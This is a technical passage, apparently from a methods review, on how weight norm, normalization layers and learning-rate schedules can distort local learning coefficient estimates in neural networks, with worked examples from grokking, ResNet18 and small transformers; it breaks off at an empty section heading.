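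In the two-layer valley, weight decay instead acts on the imbalance, w₁² − w₂². If the steps are small, the loss gradient leaves the imbalance unchanged, and weight decay shrinks it by a factor of e every 1/(2ρκ) steps. A network that reaches the valley at a = 3 then drifts slowly towards a = 1. Its estimate falls from 0.33 to about 0.15, while the loss and the function hardly change. On a plot, this would look like a model settling into a simpler solution.

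Growth in the weight norm could explain three results from Lau and colleagues. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, and found that a higher learning rate, a smaller batch size or more momentum each went with a lower LLC estimate and better test accuracy, which they interpreted as a preference for simpler networks. Most layers in a standard ResNet18 feed normalization layers, which makes their weights scale-invariant, and all three changes should make such weights grow. A smaller batch makes the gradients noisier and so raises G, and momentum raises the effective learning rate.

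A fourth result is harder to explain by the weight norm. Lau and colleagues also found that stronger L2 regularization, which for SGD is equivalent to weight decay, went with a lower estimate. But stronger regularization should shrink the scale-invariant weights, steepen the loss and raise the estimate. Either the LLC really fell, or something else outweighed the effect of the norm. For instance, the final layer of a ResNet isn't followed by a normalization layer, so its weights aren't scale-invariant.

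### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, does badly on held-out data for a long time, and then improves quite suddenly. The standard task is modular addition, in which the network is given a and b and must output the remainder of a + b after division by a prime p. Grokking is an attractive place to use the LLC because the network changes its solution. But weight decay usually shrinks the weights at the same time, which makes the LLC hard to interpret.

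*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reverse-engineered the algorithm that small transformers learn for this task. Its measures of progress towards that algorithm improve steadily before the sudden jump in test performance, so there is a mechanism to detect. But each phase of grokking coincided with an inflection point in the weight norm. Less weight decay made grokking take much longer, and without weight decay or some other regularization the networks didn't grok.

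*Omnigrok* (2022) predicts that the time to generalize is inversely proportional to the weight decay. In its experiments, very strong decay interfered with training, and networks with very weak decay generalized sooner than predicted.

The learning rate also matters, because a weight that gets no gradient from the loss shrinks by a factor of e every 1/(ρκ) steps. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) trained 7,560 networks on addition modulo 23 using SGD on the full training set, with 84 learning rates and 90 weight decay strengths. The paper gives one example of each outcome. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

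| Outcome | Learning rate | Weight decay | Steps to shrink by a factor of e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizes: over 90% accuracy on training data only | 0.87 | 0.000033 | 35,000 |
| Groks: over 90% on held-out data too | 2.36 | 0.000118 | 3,600 |
| Forgets: training accuracy passes 90%, then ends below it | 1.43 | 0.00125 | 560 |
| Never fits the training data | 28.7 | 0.00019 | 180 |

The model in the grokking example first reached 90% accuracy on held-out data after 8,300 steps. By then, weight decay alone would have shrunk an unused weight to about a tenth of its size. So any measurement that depends on the size of the weights will change during the same period as the solution.

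*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* gives the most detailed set of LLC estimates for grokking. Its main experiment used p = 53 and a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, trained on 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs. The learning rate was 0.0001, the weight decay 0.00001 and the batch size 128. The curves are averages over 100 random seeds. The sampler settings were the same throughout, with a step size of 0.0001, γ = 5, nβ = 30, and three chains of 100 burn-in steps and 600 draws each.

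The estimate, computed only from the training data, rose to a peak and then fell while validation accuracy climbed and training accuracy did not change. The paper interprets this as a move from a memorizing solution with a higher LLC to a generalizing solution with a lower one. The pattern held for other values of p, widths, learning rates and weight decays. The peak was lower at higher learning rates.

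The paper also found that the trace and the estimate rose and fell together until the end of grokking, as expected if changing curvature drove the estimate. Afterwards, the estimate kept falling to a plateau while the trace rose. The paper interprets this divergence as evidence that the estimate measures more than curvature, and suggests that weight decay was simplifying the representation while sharpening the remaining directions. The divergence shows that the estimate isn't simply proportional to the trace, but it could still be a soft count, which can fall while the trace rises.

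The nominal threshold is a curvature of 5/30, or about 0.17, but the chains were probably too short for it to apply. At these settings, the sampler needs about 4,000 steps to settle in a flat direction. In a 700-step chain, a direction contributes 1/4 only when its curvature is about 0.7.

The paper's formulas don't clearly predict a fall either. For this network they give an LLC of at most 27,136 for the memorizing solution and 80,896 for a typical generalizing one, so taken at face value the LLC should triple. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the memorizing formula treats the hidden layer's weights as fixed. According to the paper, a solution that effectively uses fewer hidden units has a lower LLC, but the trained network would have to use no more than 343 of its 1,024 units to get below 27,136, and the paper doesn't report how many it used.

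The paper also doesn't report the weight norm, so you can't tell whether the weights shrank while the estimate fell. The weight decay setting doesn't resolve this, because its effect depends on the optimizer. The baseline run lasted 100,000 passes through the training data, or about 900,000 steps. With plain SGD, weight decay alone would shrink an unused weight by less than 0.1% over that run. With the same setting, an adaptive optimizer could shrink it far more, since it can enlarge a tiny decay term when the loss gradient is also tiny.

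In informal experiments on similar small networks, the estimate followed the test loss, and the weight norm followed nearly the same curve. The norm is therefore a serious rival explanation in this setting, but none of these experiments separates the norm from the mechanism, so we can't tell which of them, if either, is responsible.

In the later training stages of Hoogland and colleagues' regression model, the estimate fell while the weight norm rose, so larger weights don't always mean a higher estimate. The norm could still affect the estimate, because weight growth before a normalization layer should lower it.

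Estimates can also drift without a phase transition. The forum post *When Does the Local Learning Coefficient Track Circuit Formation?* describes a tiny ReLU network that compresses sparse features into two dimensions. The estimate drifted about three times as much in a setting without a phase transition as in the standard setting, which has one. Weight growth is one possible reason, but the post doesn't isolate a cause.

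### Rescaling a checkpoint

The most direct test is to rescale a late checkpoint's scale-invariant weights to the norm they had at an earlier checkpoint, confirm that the outputs haven't changed, and repeat the estimate with the same sampler settings. Any difference beyond the sampler's noise comes from the scale of the weights, because the function is identical. If scaling one layer up and another down by the same factor leaves the function unchanged, you can use that to give both layers the same norm. In the valley example, moving the checkpoint from (3, 1/3) to (1, 1) lowers the estimate from 0.33 to 0.15.

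This test is worth running even when the estimate hasn't changed. Suppose a direction starts at the threshold, and a new mechanism makes the loss four times as steep along it while the weight norm doubles. The two effects cancel, so the direction contributes 0.25 both before and after. Shrinking the later checkpoint back to the earlier norm raises the contribution to 0.40, which reveals the change.

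It is best to rescale in both directions, giving the late checkpoint the early norm and the early checkpoint the late norm. The soft count isn't linear, so the two rescalings can give different values for the norm's contribution, and neither is more correct.

Lau and colleagues list an appendix experiment that verifies the scaling invariance of the LLC. Finding invariance at one checkpoint doesn't guarantee it at another, because an estimate is insensitive to rescaling only if the directions that contribute to it stay well inside the sampler's window at both scales.

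Rescaling can't show why the weights grew. A network might need larger weights to build a new circuit, in which case the norm and the mechanism would have changed for the same reason. The test also works only where the function is unchanged, so it doesn't apply to growth in a final layer that makes the output scores larger, since that changes the loss.

### Scaling the sampler with the weights

If scale-invariant weights have grown by a factor c, you can adjust the sampler instead of the weights by dividing γ by c² and multiplying the step size η by c². Given the same random numbers and mini-batches, each step of the new chain is then exactly c times as long as the corresponding step of the chain run before the weights grew. The two chains therefore have identical losses and give identical estimates, even when the loss isn't quadratic.

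Layers rarely grow by the same factor, so each layer l needs its own settings, with γ proportional to 1/‖W_l‖² and η proportional to ‖W_l‖². In effect, this makes each displacement relative to the layer's norm, which also corrects for layers that trade scale. In the valley example, the curvature in these relative coordinates is 2 at every point, so a fixed threshold of 4.6 gives an estimate of 0.15 throughout. If individual hidden units have traded scale, each unit needs its own norm.

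A trend that disappears under this scaling was probably due to the norm, but one that survives could still come from other changes in curvature, without any change in the LLC. The scaling can also cause trouble when a group of weights approaches zero, because its γ becomes very large and the sampler can hardly move it. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression model, this would freeze the collapsed normalization weights, which are the ones whose degeneracy is of interest. The new estimates also depend on relative rather than absolute changes to the weights, so you can't compare them with older published values.

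### Preconditioned samplers

A preconditioned sampler takes longer steps in some directions than in others. In each direction, it multiplies both the drift and the variance of the noise by a factor P. RMSProp, a common choice, sets P for each weight to roughly one over the recent size of its gradient.

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) compared five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, where the exact LLC is known. SGLD with RMSProp and a similar Adam-based version were accurate over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD, and their estimates varied less. They also ranked networks by LLC more accurately, which matters most for a curve over training. At the step sizes where plain SGLD reached the right average, many of its chains diverged.

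The advantage carried over to a small language model, a four-layer transformer, where SGLD with RMSProp gave consistent curves for attention heads over training and plain SGLD didn't. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version failed outright, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number. The model's true LLC isn't known, so the comparison only tests consistency.

However, preconditioning doesn't automatically remove the effect of the norm. If P multiplies both the gradient of the loss and the pull of the penalty, and the steps are small, P cancels out of the distribution. The variance in each direction is still 1/(nβ·h + γ), so the threshold is the same as before, and the estimate still depends on the norm even though the chain converges faster.

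If P multiplies the loss gradient and the noise but not the pull, the variance becomes 1/(nβ·h + γ/P), and each direction has its own threshold, γ/(P·nβ). Doubling scale-invariant weights roughly halves their gradients, so RMSProp doubles P and halves the threshold, while the curvature falls to a quarter. A direction that contributed 0.25 before the doubling then contributes 0.17, compared with 0.10 without preconditioning, so preconditioning only partly corrects for the growth. Anyone using a preconditioned sampler for this purpose needs to check how the code applies the penalty. Hitchcock and Hoogland report using the usual isotropic penalty in all their experiments.

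They also found that the errors depend on the degeneracy of the point. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical minima but underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones. The preconditioned samplers overestimated it at typical minima. Plain SGLD would therefore exaggerate the fall in the estimate when a network moves from a typical minimum to a very degenerate one. If two samplers produce falls of different sizes, that difference alone doesn't show whether the weight norm or the degeneracy is responsible.

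Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark could be used to answer that question with a small extension. In a deep linear network, multiplying one layer by any invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse leaves both the function and the LLC unchanged. Hitchcock and Hoogland already use random changes of basis to generate their test networks, chosen to keep the weights numerically well behaved. Making the layers increasingly unbalanced while holding the function fixed would show how much each sampler's estimate depends on scale alone.

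## What do normalization layers do to the estimate?

Scale invariance concerns the weights before a normalization layer, but the layer also affects the weights after it. If it removes a direction from the activations, some changes to the next weight matrix no longer affect the loss, and the LLC is lower. This contributes to changes in the LLC during training only if the number of missing directions changes.

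### The direction that LayerNorm removes

Most transformers use either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm takes the activations at one token, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then multiply the result by learned weights, and LayerNorm also adds learned biases. We assume for now that the weights are 1 and the biases are 0.

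After LayerNorm, the components always sum to zero. Suppose there are three components, a, b and c, and the next matrix computes four outputs, each a weighted sum of the three. If you add 5 to all three weights of one output, that output changes by 5·(a + b + c), which is zero. Each of the four outputs has one direction in which its weights can change without affecting it, so only 8 of the matrix's 12 dimensions affect the loss. If the loss is quadratic in those 8, the LLC is 4. After RMSNorm, no weighted sum of the components is always zero, so all 12 dimensions affect the loss, and if the loss is quadratic in them, the LLC is 6.

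Chun (2026), in *The Geometric Cost of Normalization*, proves the general result. Take a matrix with m outputs and d inputs, and suppose the inputs span only d_s dimensions, meaning that every input is a combination of d_s fixed vectors. The LLC is then m·d_s/2, which is lower than the full value m·d/2 by

m·(d − d_s) / 2

LayerNorm gives d_s = d − 1, so the LLC falls by m/2, or 2 in the example. RMSNorm puts its outputs on a sphere, which spans all d dimensions, so the LLC doesn't fall.

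The effect of a normalization layer on the estimate depends on the span of the activations, not the type of layer. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) shows how to replace a LayerNorm that directly follows a linear layer with a mathematically equivalent RMSNorm. One way is to adjust the linear layer so that its outputs already sum to zero. The next matrix then gets the same activations as before, so its LLC must also be the same.

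Chun's proof covers one linear layer with squared loss and a target that the layer can match exactly. The paper is an unrefereed preprint, and Chun only conjectures that the result extends to deep networks. The free directions exist in any network, because moving along them doesn't change the matrix's outputs or anything computed from them. But they may not lower the LLC by exactly half their number, since some might have been free anyway. In the regression model that Hoogland and colleagues trained, for example, the last matrix has five outputs but the loss uses only one. LayerNorm creates five free directions there, but four of them would be free even without it.

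At a fixed scale, the estimate can also fall by much less than the LLC. Both layers give the activations a mean square of 1, so LayerNorm puts the same total variance into fewer dimensions than RMSNorm does. In the example, if the variance is evenly spread and the loss adds up the squared errors of the four outputs, there are 8 directions with curvature 3 after LayerNorm and 12 with curvature 2 after RMSNorm. With the regression model's sampler settings, the estimates are about 3.8 after LayerNorm and 5.5 after RMSNorm. With the language model's settings, they are about 1.6 and 1.8, so the estimates differ by 0.2 while the LLCs differ by 2.

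### How well the experiments match

Chun trained single layers to copy a randomly chosen layer of the same form, then estimated their LLCs with SGLD. With four outputs, LayerNorm lowered the estimate by about 2.0 whether there were 6, 10, 14 or 18 inputs. With 12 inputs and between two and eight outputs, the fall was consistent with m/2, where m is the number of outputs. With ten outputs the estimator failed. It gave a fall of 3.68 ± 2.07 instead of the expected 5, and the runs clustered near 3 and near 7 to 8. RMSNorm made almost no difference to the estimate.

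In another test, inputs confined to a plane gave an estimate of 9.9, compared with 12.0 for unconfined inputs. The difference is close to the predicted 2, but both values are too high for a layer with five inputs, four outputs and no bias, which should give 8 and 10. They fit a layer with a bias, which should give 10 and 12, so the code may have included one.

When Chun then added a bump to the plane, the estimate rose gradually with the bump's height, although in theory any bump restores the full span and the LLC jumps back up at once. At height 1, a wide bump raised the estimate by 1.3, while a narrow one, which affected few data points, raised it by only 0.1. The soft count behaves this way because a direction in which the activations hardly vary has very low curvature.

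Softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1, also confines its outputs to a plane, but this plane doesn't pass through the origin. If the next layer has no bias, its inputs still span every dimension, so the LLC shouldn't fall. If it has a bias, you can add a constant to every weight of an output and subtract the same constant from its bias without changing the result, so the LLC should fall by m/2. Chun tested this with Gaussian inputs shifted to sum to 1. The estimate fell by 2.26 with a bias, where theory predicts 2.0, and rose by 0.24 without one.

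Chun conjectured that the fall would also be m/2, which is 2 here, if a LayerNorm came after the matrix instead of a bias. Over five seeds, the measured fall was −0.92 ± 0.86, so the estimate rose. Chun attributes the mismatch to the estimator, but the conjecture itself looks doubtful. LayerNorm cancels a shift only if it is the same for all m outputs, and it does so for any inputs, so confining the inputs to a plane shouldn't create new free directions. That gives a predicted fall of 0, which is much closer to the measurement than 2 is. Either way, the estimator was noisy in the case that most resembles a transformer, where the outputs of most matrices eventually pass through another normalization layer.

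### A fixed offset and a changing span

A fall of m/2 per layer can be much larger than the change in the estimate during training. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activations into scores for 5,000 tokens, follows a LayerNorm and has its own bias. LayerNorm therefore creates 5,000 free directions, which could lower the LLC by up to 2,500, while the estimate rose by 58 over the whole training run. The matrix has the same number of free directions at every checkpoint, so their effect cancels when you compare checkpoints. This offset matters when you compare a LayerNorm network with an RMSNorm network, but it can't by itself make the estimate rise or fall during training.

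The learned weights don't change this as long as none of them is zero. If LayerNorm multiplies component i by g_i, the sum of the outputs, each divided by its g_i, is constant. The outputs therefore still don't vary along one direction, though that direction depends on the weights. *Dead Directions* (2026) proves this and shows that RMSNorm has no such direction. In *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) found the predicted direction in all nine LayerNorm models they tested and in none of the five RMSNorm models. They also tested eight checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a public language model, from step 1 to step 143,000. At every checkpoint, the direction in which the activations varied least matched the prediction with a cosine of at least 0.998.

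When a learned weight reaches zero, its component has the same value for every input. The first zero doesn't change the number of missing directions, because it only tilts the existing one onto that component. Each further zero adds another missing direction, which can lower the LLC of the next matrix by up to m/2.

LayerNorm's learned bias can also raise the LLC, because it moves the plane of activations away from the origin. This makes no difference if the next layer has its own bias. Without one, the activations now span all d dimensions, and the LLC of that layer's weight matrix, taken alone, rises by m/2. LayerNorm biases usually start at zero, so this could make the estimate for one matrix rise early in training. It could happen in Hoogland and colleagues' regression model, whose attention matrices have no biases.

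The shift can be substantial in trained models. In the first block of Pythia-70M, Shirodkar and Narayanan report a mean square of 2.40 along the predicted direction and about 0.002 along the weakest direction. They conclude that training opens further dead directions. However, the activations can't vary along the predicted direction, so the 2.40 must come from the learned bias. The large ratio between the two numbers therefore partly reflects the shifted plane and isn't clear evidence that the span shrank.

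### The collapse in the regression model

The clearest case of a possible change in span is the collapse of the regression model's normalization weights in stages LR3 and LR4, when the estimate fell by 12.3 and then by 44.1. Once most of the last LayerNorm's 64 learned weights had gone to zero, the prediction depended on only a few of the 64 components. Among the earlier layers, Hoogland and colleagues saw the clearest collapse in the LayerNorm before the first attention block. The training objective did not explicitly reward small weights.

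Behind Hoogland and colleagues' conjecture that the collapse explains part of the fall is an argument about the rank of a linear map, which is the number of dimensions that its outputs span. If the rank falls from r to r′ and the next layer has D outputs, then D·(r − r′) of the next layer's weights stop mattering, and the LLC falls by

D·(r − r′) / 2

This is Chun's formula again, with the rank as the span.

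The size of this effect depends heavily on the widths of the layers. The first LayerNorm feeds the query, key and value matrices, which have 192 outputs in total, so after the first zero, each further weight that reaches exactly zero could lower the LLC by up to 96. That is more than the estimate's total fall of 56. The last LayerNorm feeds only one output that affects the loss, so the same formula gives 1/2 per weight.

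The formula also leaves out the normalization weights. When one of them is zero, the matrix column it feeds can change without affecting the output, but moving the normalization weight away from zero still changes the output unless the column is zero too. Counting this direction reduces the fall in the LLC from D/2 to (D − 1)/2, and the algebra gives the same answer if the column is also zero. For the last LayerNorm, the fall is then zero. So the most complete collapse shouldn't lower the LLC through the matrix it feeds, though it could do so through earlier layers, where weights that write to a collapsed component can then affect the prediction only by changing the mean and spread that LayerNorm uses.

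Hoogland and colleagues caution that the model's ranks fall only approximately. The embedding, which maps each five-number input token to 64 activations, still had rank five after its weakest component came to explain 2.9% of the variance in the activations, compared with roughly 24% for each of the others. A LayerNorm also separates the embedding from the next linear layer, which the rank argument doesn't account for. The researchers expect weights below some threshold to be effectively zero, but they don't know the threshold.

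The sampler's settings give the estimate a curvature threshold. Ignoring the learned bias, shrinking a normalization weight g by some factor divides the curvature of the matrix weights it feeds by the square of that factor. If the curvature is 2 at g = 1, then with the regression model's threshold of 0.2, each of those matrix weights contributes 0.45 to the estimate at g = 1, 0.25 at g = 0.32 and 0.05 at g = 0.1. The estimate therefore falls as g shrinks, even though the LLC doesn't change until g is exactly zero.

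This can happen even when the network's function stays the same. If g shrinks tenfold and the column it feeds grows tenfold, the outputs don't change. But in the first attention block, each of the 192 weights in that column loses 99% of its curvature, while only g gains any. Hoogland and colleagues show that both sets of weights shrank in the unembedding, so this rescaling didn't happen there. For the earlier layers, they show only the normalization weights.

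### Simplification or disuse

One reading of LR3 and LR4 is that the computation really became simpler. The model used fewer components to make its prediction and got worse at in-context learning on unusually large inputs. Several attention heads had also settled into patterns that don't depend on the input. On this reading, the estimate fell because the model switched to a simpler, less general method that works on typical inputs.

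The algorithm may also have stayed essentially the same while unused parameters dropped out. The test loss fell by only 0.12 over the two stages. Watanabe's theory gives a reason to expect this, because a Bayesian learner with enough data prefers the solution with the lower LLC when two have equal loss. But Hoogland and colleagues point out that gradient training isn't Bayesian inference, so the theory doesn't show that this preference caused the collapse.

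The timing slightly favours disuse as the explanation for the larger fall. In the detailed measurements, performance on inputs with more than about three times the usual variance got worse between steps 75,000 and 130,000. Most of that period was in LR3, when the estimate fell by 12.3. The larger fall, of 44.1, came in LR4, when the collapse spread to the wide layers. This is weak evidence, since both changes could have a common cause, and Hoogland and colleagues say they may have missed other drivers.

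### Batch normalization

Batch normalization, common in image classifiers, computes each feature's mean and spread over a mini-batch rather than over the components of one token. During training, the output for one example therefore depends on the whole batch, as *Uncertainty Estimation via Stochastic Batch Normalization* (2018) explains. In evaluation mode, the layer uses running averages from earlier batches.

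The choice of mode changes the loss being sampled. In training mode, rescaling the weights that produce a feature has no effect on the normalized feature. In evaluation mode, the spread used for normalization is fixed, so doubling those weights doubles the feature. If the sampler holds the layer's learned weight and bias fixed, evaluation mode can add one direction with curvature per feature, which can raise the LLC by up to 1/2 per feature. If the sampler also moves the learned weight, a change in that weight can cancel the doubling. This removes the difference in the LLC, but the estimates can still differ because the curvatures do.

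Mixing the modes is worse because, if the sampler runs in training mode but the reference loss comes from evaluation mode, the estimate includes any gap between the two losses, multiplied by nβ. With nβ = 66.7, a gap of 0.1 adds or subtracts 6.7. This gap can change during training, because the running averages lag behind when the weights change quickly. *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) warns that unstable training can make the running averages wrong and the test loss spiky. One of its remedies is to pass the training data through the network again before evaluating the loss.

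Researchers should use the same mode and recompute the averages in the same way at every checkpoint. They also need to decide how to handle the averages as the sampler moves. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026), which uses SGLD for sleep scoring, stores the running averages with each sample and does not sample the normalization weights. If the averages change along the chain, the loss function changes too, so an LLC estimate is easier to interpret when the averages are fixed.

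### Folding, freezing and excluding

You can try tests for a collapse on the five-weight toy network from the first section. Its weights move from g = 1 with every v at 0 to g = 0 with v₁ = 1, while its output stays at zero.

| Weights that count | LLC before | LLC after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 2 | 1/2 | −3/2 |
| v only, with g frozen | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| v after folding g into it | 2 | 2 | 0 |

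You can fold a LayerNorm into the next layer by multiplying each column of the next matrix by the normalization weight that feeds it, and adding the effect of the LayerNorm's bias to the next layer's bias, creating one if necessary. You then set the normalization weights to 1 and their biases to 0. The network's outputs should be the same up to rounding. After doing this at both checkpoints, you can estimate again, leaving the normalization weights and biases out of the sampling.

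After folding, a collapsed component has a column of zeros in the matrix, but those zeros count as ordinary weights because changing them changes the output. A fall in the estimate that came only from the normalization weights therefore disappears. Folding also removes any trade-off in scale between the normalization weights and the matrix. If the estimate still falls, something else is the cause, perhaps a loss of rank before the LayerNorm or a simpler function. Folded and unfolded estimates aren't comparable, so either both checkpoints should be folded or neither should.

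You can also estimate a refined LLC, which counts only some of the weights. Excluding only the normalization weights doesn't remove the effect of a collapse in one layer, as the second row of the table shows. While the sampler holds g at zero, the weights that g feeds can change without affecting the loss, so the estimate falls further. To remove the effect, you also have to exclude the matrix columns fed by the collapsed weights, and exclude the same weights at both checkpoints. If the estimate for the remaining weights still falls by nearly as much, the excluded weights contributed little to the fall.

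Freezing the normalization weights during training takes more compute but tests the cause more directly. You could restart the regression model at the end of LR2, hold its normalization weights at their current values and continue training as before. If the estimate no longer fell but the model still got worse on large inputs, the collapse of these weights would be the better explanation for the original fall. If the estimate fell anyway, the collapse wouldn't be necessary for it. The network might learn a different solution with these weights frozen, so it would be best to repeat the experiment with several seeds and compare the attention patterns as well as the loss.

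## Can learning-rate warmup and decay produce a rise or a fall?

Yes, decay can raise the estimate and warmup can lower it. A high learning rate keeps the weights above the lowest loss in their neighbourhood, which lowers the estimate. When the rate decays, the weights settle and the estimate rises, even if no mechanism has formed. The learning rate also limits how steep the loss can be around the weights, which can have the same effects. This matters for most language models, since developers commonly train them with a warmup and then a gradual decay to a tenth of the peak rate, as Bergsma, Dey and colleagues describe.

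### Above the valley floor

You can picture the loss late in training as a river valley. It rises steeply on both sides of the river and falls slowly downstream. Training moves the weights downstream, while noise in the mini-batch gradients keeps pushing them up the sides.

Along a steep direction with curvature h, a step of plain SGD with learning rate ρ multiplies the distance from the valley floor by 1 − ρh and adds ρ times the gradient noise. If the noise has variance s² and ρh is small, the variance of the distance settles at about ρs²/(2h). The average height above the floor is ½h times that, which is

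ρs²/4

for each direction. Halving the learning rate therefore halves the height. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) derives the same scaling, with a spread around the floor that is proportional to the square root of the learning rate.

The excess loss is the loss at the checkpoint minus the lowest loss in its neighbourhood. When the learning rate falls, the excess loss shrinks quickly in steep directions. The distance to the minimum along such a direction shrinks by a factor of e every 1/(ρh) steps, where ρh is the learning rate times the curvature. With a curvature of 50 and a learning rate of 0.001, that is 20 steps.

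### What a slope does to the estimate

At a checkpoint above the floor, the loss has a slope g as well as a curvature h in each direction, so moving a distance x changes it by gx + ½hx². Write t for nβ. The samples still follow a bell curve with variance 1/(th + γ), but its centre now lies tg/(th + γ) downhill from the checkpoint. If you average the loss over this curve, subtract the reference loss and multiply by t, the direction contributes

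½·th/(th + γ) − t²g²·(th + 2γ) / (2·(th + γ)²)

The first term is the soft count from before, and the second is the amount the slope subtracts from it. If h is 0, as on Cai's straight slope, only −t²g²/γ is left, so the estimate is negative.

If γ is negligible, the slope takes off tg²/(2h). The bottom of the parabola lies exactly g²/(2h) below the checkpoint, so this is t times the excess loss in that direction. Adding up the directions gives a simple rule for weak localization:

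estimate ≈ LLC − nβ × excess loss

The reasoning behind the rule doesn't require a quadratic loss. The samples from a weakly localized sampler don't depend on where it started, so a checkpoint above the floor has the same mean sampled loss as one on the floor, but a higher reference loss.

Suppose a checkpoint has an excess loss of 0.05 nats and nβ is 21.7, the value for the language model that Hoogland and colleagues trained. If learning-rate decay removes the excess, the estimate rises by about 1.1 with no new mechanism. For comparison, the estimate rose by 1.77 over all of stage LM5. With the theoretical nβ of about 324,000, removing the same 0.05 nats would raise the estimate by 16,200.

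The next table shows how much a slope of 0.1 takes off at the sampler settings for their two models.

| Curvature | Taken off, language model settings | Taken off, regression model settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.047 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.32 |
| 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.072 |
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

A given slope lowers the estimate most in a flat direction, because the sampler can follow it furthest there. So if no curvature is negative, all the slopes together lower the estimate by at most (nβ)²/γ times the squared length of the gradient. The factor (nβ)²/γ is 4.7 for the language model and about 334 for the regression model.

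The ceiling is useful even when the learning rate is constant, as it was for the language model. The model's estimate rose by 26.4 in stage LM1. In principle, this could happen if the gradient's length fell from at least 2.4 at the start of the stage to nearly zero by the end. Measuring the gradient at those two checkpoints would show whether it shrank that much.

### Does strong localization solve the problem?

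Hoogland and colleagues rely on a large γ to keep their estimates stable away from minima. They also cite earlier experiments on small autoencoders, where the estimator gave sensible results at such points, but why it works there is still an open theoretical problem.

For a quadratic loss, you can calculate how much protection γ gives. If the penalty reduces a direction's soft count to a fraction r of the full 1/2, the slope formula subtracts a fraction 1 − (1 − r)² of nβ times the excess loss in that direction. At the curvature threshold, r is 1/2, so the direction loses half its soft count, but the formula still subtracts three quarters of nβ times its excess loss. The fraction is 99% when the curvature is ten times the threshold and 17% when it is a tenth of the threshold.

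So γ mainly suppresses slopes in flat directions. The excess loss from a high learning rate is probably mostly in steep directions, where the gradient noise tends to be larger. Stable estimates show that the chains aren't escaping to distant regions of lower loss, but the estimates can still include the effect of the excess loss.

The same problem affects a common way of choosing γ. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) sets γ so that small changes to it don't affect the estimate. This is a reasonable check for flat slopes, where the error is proportional to 1/γ. But at the language model's settings, an excess in a direction with curvature 50 lowers the estimate by an amount that changes less than 2% when γ is doubled. An estimate can therefore pass this check and still include nearly all of the excess's effect.

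*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* warns that γ "stabilizes runs but changes the target" and recommends raising nβ before using γ. That is sensible at a true minimum, but above the valley floor a larger nβ multiplies the excess loss by a larger number. The paper also describes correcting for bias by fitting a line to estimates at several temperatures against 1/log(nβ) and taking the intercept. This correction can't remove the error from excess loss, which grows in proportion to nβ.

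The best evidence for the estimator at trained weights comes from deep linear networks, which Lau and colleagues trained using SGD at a learning rate of 0.01 on targets with almost no noise. A network that fits such data exactly has a zero gradient on every mini-batch, so its weights can settle at a minimum of the loss even at a constant learning rate. This also limits what the evidence shows about language models, whose gradients stay noisy because they can't predict every next token.

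If the excess loss were the same at every checkpoint, it would only shift the whole curve. The excess loss may be roughly constant late in a run with a constant learning rate, but it can't be during warmup or decay.

### How the learning rate limits curvature

Gradient descent, like the sampler, diverges in a direction where the curvature is too large for its step size. For gradient descent with step size ρ, the limit is 2/ρ. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, therefore can't stay far above 2/ρ for long.

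Under full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness often rises to 2/ρ, where ρ is the learning rate, and then stays close to that value. *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (2025) describes these two phases, called progressive sharpening and the edge of stability. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) explains that if the learning rate is large from the start, the sharpness can fall before it climbs back to 2/ρ. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), progressive sharpening happens only when the learning rate is small enough. With mini-batches, the sharpness depends strongly on both the learning rate and the batch size, according to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026).

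Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 during warmup lowers the ceiling on curvature from 200 to 20, and decay raises it again. Changing the ceiling alone has very little effect on the estimate. At the regression model's settings, ignoring the step-size bias, a direction contributes practically 1/2 at a curvature of 200 and 0.495 at 20.

The estimate changes much more if the directions with lower curvature flatten as well. Suppose a network has 100 directions in each tenfold interval of curvature, over a wide range around the threshold. If all the curvatures fall by a factor of ten, the soft count falls by 100 and the estimate by 50. Growth of scale-invariant weights can cause this uniform drop.

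Most language models are trained with adaptive optimizers, for which the ceiling isn't simply 2/ρ. In *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) mention earlier findings that warmup pushes SGD towards flatter regions, but they consider it less clear how curvature affects optimizers like Adam. In their experiments on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, runs without warmup made faster progress at first, then fell behind and never caught up. Two runs with different warmups may therefore end up with different solutions, in which case a difference in their estimates could be a real difference in the LLC.

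*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) provides some direct evidence on decay in language models. It tested how far the learning rate could rise at each checkpoint before training diverged. Six runs were at the edge of stability at most of the checkpoints before a sudden drop in the rate. In the three with a peak rate of 0.002, no checkpoint was at the edge after the rate fell to 60%, 45% or 30% of its peak. After the drop to 60%, the median checkpoint could tolerate about 1.3 times the new rate. This factor would have been about 1.7 if the curvature had stayed the same, so the curvature probably increased somewhat after the drop.

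With a gradual decay, the most negative curvature shrank from about −850 to between −56 and −540 once the learning rate was below half its peak. In a direction with negative curvature, the loss falls on both sides, which lowers the estimate, so the estimate should rise as this curvature shrinks. Excess loss, sharpening and shrinking negative curvature can all make the estimate rise during decay, so you can't tell from a rise alone which of them caused it.

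### Learning rate, batch size and momentum in ResNet18

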